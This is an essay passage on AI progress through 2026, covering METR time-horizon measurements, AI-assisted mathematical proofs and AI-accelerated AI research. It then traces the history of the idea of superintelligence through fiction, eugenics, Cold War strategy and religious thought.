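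A model trained on text first no longer has to search at random. If it already gets each of a solution's 1,000 components right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts. Those successes are frequent enough for the rewards to start improving the model. If practice then raises its accuracy on each component to 99.9%, it will succeed in more than a third of its attempts.

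Good came closest to predicting this with his network that learned by reward and punishment. But he relied on a theory of the brain, and today's networks have borrowed little from the brain beyond the idea of simple connected units. When Moravec estimated the computing power needed for AI, he assumed that programmers would know what each group of neurons does. They never found out, and training made that knowledge unnecessary.

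Bostrom had preferred a mathematical design because programmers would have to understand what they were making. Engineers can build a machine learning model without that understanding. They write the learning procedure, choose the data and set the tests, but they can't read most of what the weights contain. This also makes the models harder to edit than Bostrom expected digital minds to be, so developers mostly retrain them.

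Much of the remaining progress came from spending more on computing. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took more than half a million times as many operations as training AlexNet. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark scores can settle the question. They also think the human contribution has moved elsewhere rather than shrunk, which fits machine learning, since its designers choose the tests and leave the machine to find the answers.

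### The length of tasks

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

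Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can manage, with difficulty measured by the time a person needs. The model itself usually finishes several times faster.

The table uses METR's estimates. The February 2026 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the November figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

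| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | |

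METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 7 months from 2019 to 2025 and about 4.3 months since 2023. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year. If that continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about September 2028, compared with the middle of 2030 at the 7-month rate.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for such gaps in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The November figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the last row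 of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others.

It is harder to tell how closely the tasks resemble real work. METR designs them to be self-contained and scorable by a program, and compares the models with people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code would often be much faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam compares such tests with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes.

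Naam's 26.7 hours was converted from a different index, not measured by METR, and some of the tasks employees give an AI may be impossible. Those problems could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of a hundred. Messy work, with missing context and no clear test of success, is evidently much harder for the models than METR's tasks.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one of the seven had been solved before. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the model proved them "fatally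 flawed". Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version concerns what can happen when the forces driving the fluid are mathematically well behaved.

OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

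The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns a function whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, tried and failed to prove the hypothesis that August. The attempt did raise the proven share of zeros on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that there are no zeros in a strip near the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts have worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens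 Now?* (2026).

On 20 November, less than fifteen weeks after Anthropic reported the failure, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read them all. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers and confirmed the proof the next day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

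Alpöge also tried to produce a version people could read. It passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that this one doesn't count as a real proof because people must be able to share and understand a real proof.

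They describe well what mathematicians want from a proof, and Terence Tao has likewise urged his colleagues to put less value on being first and more on digesting results. But whether the Lean file counts as a proof depends on how the word is defined. The hypothesis is true, and people had failed to establish it for 167 years. The objection is right that in November the machine couldn't explain its result to an expert.

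### Work without an answer key

Outside mathematics and programming, the record is much more mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in those two fields, and suggested that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Epoch AI then tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Graded by hand, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts, had trouble picking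 out the important findings and chose their own output over better human work.

METR found something similar when it added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small tests by organisations that specialise in AI, but their results are consistent with Naam's figures.

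### How much of the definition the models meet

Bostrom's older definition requires a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains, and to be so in practically every field. The best models of late 2026 have a strong claim to meet the first condition in proving theorems. They qualify as domain-specific superintelligences at least as well as Deep Blue did, and their domain is much broader than chess. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof complicates the claim a little, since some of the credit belongs to a person and a machine working together.

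The claim is weaker for programming. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those people had about five years' experience on average, so beating them doesn't show that models greatly exceed the best programmers.

By December 2026 no public model was a superintelligence in the general sense, because the models clearly failed the requirement of "practically every field". They couldn't do an Epoch analyst's job to the expected standard, so they weren't far above the best analysts. The definition also includes general wisdom, which has no agreed test, but choosing what is worth measuring and recognising a good argument are reasonable samples of it, and people still did better at both.

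### AI research on AI

Good expected machines to take over the design of better machines, and they have begun to do part of that work. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without that help.

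Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

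METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small pilot. Researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from a few months of progress in models. Researchers could measure success by timing the program, so the pilot provides little evidence about choosing what to research.

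Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and concludes that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That is a lot to infer from one doubling. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve, and nobody has yet published a second measurement to compare with this one.

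### The forecasts

METR's findings persuaded some forecasters to bring their dates forward. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. The update forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development greatly. It gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

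Later in November, Legg gave a 65% chance of reaching a less demanding target before 2028. He forecast "Minimal AGI", roughly a machine that can do the mental work ordinary people can do. His view has been unusually steady. In 2011, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

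Surveys of AI researchers give later dates still, but they are older. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. A machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly affected the answers. Sarma and colleagues also warn that too few forecasts have been resolved to show whose methods are reliable.

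Recent results fit the faster forecasts better. Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but it comes from harder tasks. Naam's evidence is the best reason to give Erdil's dates some weight, because the skills that models still lack are the ones that METR's task lengths measure least.

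### Why the other routes fell behind

Machine learning is ahead of other routes partly because each new model takes little time to develop. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, roughly doubled. At that rate, a company could release 134 models in one human generation of 28 years.

Perfect copying multiplies the benefit of each round, because a company pays for training once and can then run the model on as many machines as it likes. Uploading is the only other route that would share this advantage.

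Developers can also test a new model within hours by running it on thousands of problems with known answers, and they can use the same problems to train the next model. Researchers who scanned a human brain to emulate it could check how accurately they had traced it, but they wouldn't know whether the emulation could think until it was nearly complete.

Probably the largest difference is that a half-finished AI is useful. Millions of people paid for language models that made frequent mistakes, but nobody would pay to run a half-finished brain emulation. Good had doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million before an ultraintelligent machine existed. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web.

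OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in those three months, so its customers covered a little under half of its costs and investors covered the rest. The next round of training therefore depends on investors' continued confidence as well as on sales. No other route has had backing on that scale. Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost $100 billion, which is less than five times what OpenAI spent in that quarter.

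## What the idea owes to fiction and to eugenics

The aim of building a superintelligence is older than the companies now pursuing it, and scholars disagree about where it came from. Some trace it to science fiction, others to eugenics, Cold War strategy or religion. Each account depends on evidence that people took the idea from somebody else, and that evidence varies greatly in strength.

### Borrowing between fiction and research

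In the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), Stapledon himself acknowledged that Bernal's "fascinating little book" had suggested some of his ideas about artificial planets, but he did not mention brains. His great brain had appeared in 1930, a year after Bernal's book. He may have taken that from Bernal too, but the preface does not show that he did.

Scientists also borrowed from Stapledon. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that advanced civilisations might build shells around their suns to capture their energy. According to the University of Liverpool's *life without space*, Dyson later conceded that he had got the idea from *Star Maker*. Many other borrowings are impossible to trace. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D* notes that writers used Bernal's ideas for decades, "some knowingly, some ignorant" of his book.

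Neither admission concerns superintelligence, for which the best evidence comes from people who worked in both research and fiction. Good had already published his argument about ultraintelligent machines when he went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009). Clarke then used the names of Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky to explain how the computer HAL 9000 could think, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. In this case, research came before fiction. But Good also read fiction, and Geraci and Robinson (2019) note in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that he advised his readers to take it seriously.

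Vinge's theory came partly from a problem novelists faced. In *Technological Singularity*, he suggested that science fiction writers may have felt the singularity's effects first. When they tried to write specific stories about what technology would do, they met "an opaque wall across the future".

Most other links rest on resemblance alone. Dates can at least show who could not have copied whom.

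| Idea | Early nonfiction | Early fiction | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing babies outside the womb | Haldane, 1923 | Flagg, 1927 | Flagg's "ectogenic incubators" |
| Keeping a severed head or brain alive | Brown-Séquard, 1850s | Ulbach, 1860 | Resemblance |
| Joining several brains together | Bernal, 1929 | Keller, 1929 | Resemblance |
| A machine that designs a better one | Good, 1959 | Campbell, 1932 | Resemblance |
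| Running a copied mind on a machine | Martin, 1971 | Pohl, 1955 | Resemblance |

Francis Flagg's story "The Machine Man of Ardathia" appeared in an American pulp magazine. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* infers from the story's incubators that Flagg knew Haldane's work. Flagg's future people also have machinery built into their bodies as embryos. The story came out two years before Bernal's book, although Clarke thought Bernal was probably the first to imagine combining people with machines.

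Fiction mostly followed science until the 1920s. Superhumans became popular in fiction after Lamarck and Darwin, and artificial wombs after Haldane. Fiction then led for several decades. Campbell published his fiction about self-improving machines 27 years before Good wrote about an intelligence explosion. Science has led again since 2012, because the methods that worked came from image-recognition contests and language data, and no novelist had described them.

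Fiction supplied some designs specific enough to check, though it never supplied a working part. Stapledon gave the dimensions of the brain he imagined, so a reader can calculate how much heat it would produce. HAL and Colossus also showed a wide public what losing control of a machine might look like, while Good's warnings reached far fewer people. Stories in which a mind keeps getting more intelligent encouraged readers to think of intelligence as one scale, but novelists did not invent that habit, since Galton had already put people in ranked grades in 1869.

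### Intelligence as a ranking

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) argues that people have long used intelligence to justify power. Aristotle held that a man who lacks reason is a slave by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Christians valued piety above cleverness and kings claimed to rule by divine or inherited right. From the seventeenth century, Europeans seeking to justify conquest and slavery returned to Aristotle's argument.

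Galton and his successors expressed the ranking in numbers. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists who supported eugenics adapted it to rank everybody. Lewis Terman, who published a revised version in 1916, predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". The US Army tested 1.75 million men during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to place "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about much stricter immigration laws.

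Cave thinks this history helps to explain the fear of superintelligence. People who learned that the cleverest are entitled to rule will expect a cleverer machine to rule them. He expects the fear to be greatest among affluent white men, whose position has rested on that argument, and quotes the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that they are the loudest voices on the subject.

This plausibly explains why the fear appeals to some people more than others. It doesn't explain Good's practical worry that people could not rely on switching the machine off. Cave takes no side on the science of general intelligence and accepts that its history does not discredit all mental testing.

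Researchers can measure how well a single scale describes a group of minds. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated AI models as if they were people sitting a set of tests. Nineteen models had taken the same five tests, and a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with the 40–60% typical of human beings. Ranking those models on one scale therefore lost little information. But the scores agree partly because early models were bad at everything and later ones improved across the board, and partly because models learn from overlapping data. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) cautions that this kind of analysis can show that a common cause is possible but cannot rule out other explanations.

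On four of the tests, the single factor's share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models released after "reasoning" models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer suggests that AI may be becoming more specialised. But the later group contained only four models, and four models with unrelated scores would typically give a figure of about 60%. Many more models are needed to find out whether the single factor's share is really falling.

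Other critics question whether intelligence should rank so high on any scale. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) observes that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence and that mass extinctions have not spared clever animals. That is a fair reason to doubt that intelligence helps a species last, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can build more of it or whether a company would find it useful for work such as proving theorems.

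### The eugenics argument

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the stronger claim that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities or more, descends from eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes the values behind much of the effort as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

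*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument linking the race to build AGI to eugenics. Galton's followers tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other new technologies raised hopes of improving people within one generation. Gebru and Torres say this wave is exemplified by seven overlapping movements, whose names form the acronym "TESCREAL". They include transhumanism, which aims to overcome human limits through technology, and effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. The movements share members, wealthy backers and a preoccupation with IQ, and Gebru and Torres find the first eugenicists' contempt for supposedly inferior people widespread among them. They accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these beliefs,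 but think the beliefs still drive the race.

Part of the idea's descent from eugenics is well documented. The British biologist Julian Huxley sketched transhumanism in February 1951 as a new religion for the future, according to *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025). He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia. The machine route to superintelligence also has traces of eugenics. Ashby measured his intelligence amplifier in IQ points, and Good thought that if machines reached a limit, specially bred men and women might find a way past it.

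Huxley's influence on today's laboratories is less certain. Dunér notes that present-day transhumanists seldom discuss him at length. She proposes that the movement has wider origins, in evolutionary thinking, experimental biology and medicine, and the loss of certainty that came with Darwinism and modern life. Eugenics drew on many of the same sources, which may explain some of what the two movements share. Two of the boldest thinkers of the 1920s also criticized eugenics. Haldane ridiculed it, and Bernal thought it could achieve too little. In 1863, two years before Galton proposed breeding people for talent, Butler had already written about machines succeeding humanity.

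Several early eugenicists opposed coercion, including the English writer Havelock Ellis. In the 1930s Britain's Eugenics Society campaigned for voluntary sterilisation, while American states sterilised tens of thousands of people by law. American eugenicists also used persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes county fairs where families competed for prizes much as livestock did. That some eugenicists opposed coercion is a weak reply to Gebru and Torres, who object to ranking people as well as to using force. The point carries more weight for embryo selection, the route that most resembles eugenics. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay by a supporter of reproductive genetics, condemns forced sterilisation and social pressure on parents and looks for principles that would prevent them.

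A much better reply is that a claim can have shameful origins and still be true. Galton also devised the statistical idea of correlation, and two other eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, built much of modern statistics. Gebru has used statistics to expose bias in face-recognition software, and the field's history doesn't make her results less sound. Turing's case for thinking machines began with a proof about computation, and Good's began with the observation that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A reader can check both starting points without knowing anything about Galton.

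In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label picks out some shared assumptions, such as the belief that human minds are not unique. But people who share them can want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay costs lives. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is factual, because how much people worry about AI compared with other problems depends on whether they think it might kill everyone within 30 years.

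The best part of the case against AGI does not depend on the idea's historical ties to eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do anything, because they cannot say what it should and should not be used for. Evaluators do test general models for particular dangers, but nobody can test every use.

### The Cold War and the apocalypse

James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) starts the story in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, where American strategists planned for nuclear war. He argues that RAND encouraged people to see intelligence as pure calculation, cut off from culture and politics. Von Neumann and Good extrapolated from that view, and others repeated their guesses until they sounded like prophecy. Yudkowsky's circle then produced intricate theories about a machine that didn't exist, and Bostrom made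 those theories respectable. O'Sullivan compares the theories to medieval theology. Today, he says, the prophecy helps companies raise money and draws attention away from present harms, such as the software that controls warehouse workers.

Good's career fits this account, since he spent a decade after the war on classified work for British intelligence, according to Virginia Tech. The dates fit less well, because Turing described his universal machine in 1936, and in 1932 Campbell wrote about machines that redesigned themselves. O'Sullivan also credits von Neumann with a "singularity" in which machines improve their own design, citing the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollections. But the conversation Ulam recalled was about the accelerating progress of technology in general. Von Neumann did say, in his lectures on automata, that machines might build more complex machines.

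O'Sullivan is right that forecasters have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and Good's dates have all passed. But in 2011 Legg gave even odds of it arriving by 2028, and he has not kept postponing the date. O'Sullivan's point about money is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products, but not to discount a proof that independent mathematicians have checked.

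The religious reading fits some writers closely. Geraci and Robinson say that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world. Moravec and Kurzweil separate the mind from a body that learns slowly and dies, and they promise a glorious new world of computation that people can enter by uploading themselves. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns for a thousand years before a new Earth replaces the old one. The forecasters likewise expect a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

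Most of the evidence here is resemblance, which doesn't prove borrowing from religion any more than it proves borrowing from fiction. But some of the borrowing was deliberate. Huxley called transhumanism a religion, and Bernal named his book after the three traditional enemies of the Christian soul. Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for purpose in improving this world, and sees nothing sinister in it. Good's work doesn't fit the pattern well, because much of his best-known paper is about costs and components.

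A forecast's religious structure is also a poor guide to whether it will come true. Moravec promised immortality, but he also predicted roughly when cheap computers would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second. Cave wrote in *AI vs IQ* that he "used to be a sceptic" about the singularity, largely because of the quasi-religious awe around it. We can learn something about the believers from that awe, but we have to judge Moravec's forecast about computers by the speed and price of actual chips.

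### What an origin can show

The historian Thomas Moynihan, in *Predicting the Future of Mind*, suggests a more sympathetic use of this history. He thinks people often adopt an idea because it is available, even though it arose for another purpose, and that old metaphors can colour a later theory even when good evidence supports the theory. On this view, the Great Chain of Being could have both helped people imagine minds above the human level and misled them about what such minds would be like.

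Moynihan also collects confident denials that proved wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever know what stars are made of, but within a few decades astronomers were finding out by analysing their light. In 1928 Robert Millikan, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, thought atomic energy might at most run a few popcorn stands. Knowing where Comte and Millikan got their opinions would not have settled either question.

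The origins of an idea affect how much weight to give to agreement about it. Clarke explained Good's argument to the public, Chalmers rebuilt it, and Bostrom worked from Moravec's estimates, so their shared belief that superintelligence is possible is much weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgements. Independent invention of the idea would be only slightly better evidence, because the idea might come easily to people who have seen machines improve.

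Tracing an idea can also uncover an untested assumption. Wells gave his future humans enormous brains because Victorian scientists associated brain size with intelligence, and Stapledon and the pulp writers kept the association. Following it from book to book can't show whether it is true. That takes comparisons of people's brain sizes and intelligence test scores, which show that the link is weak.
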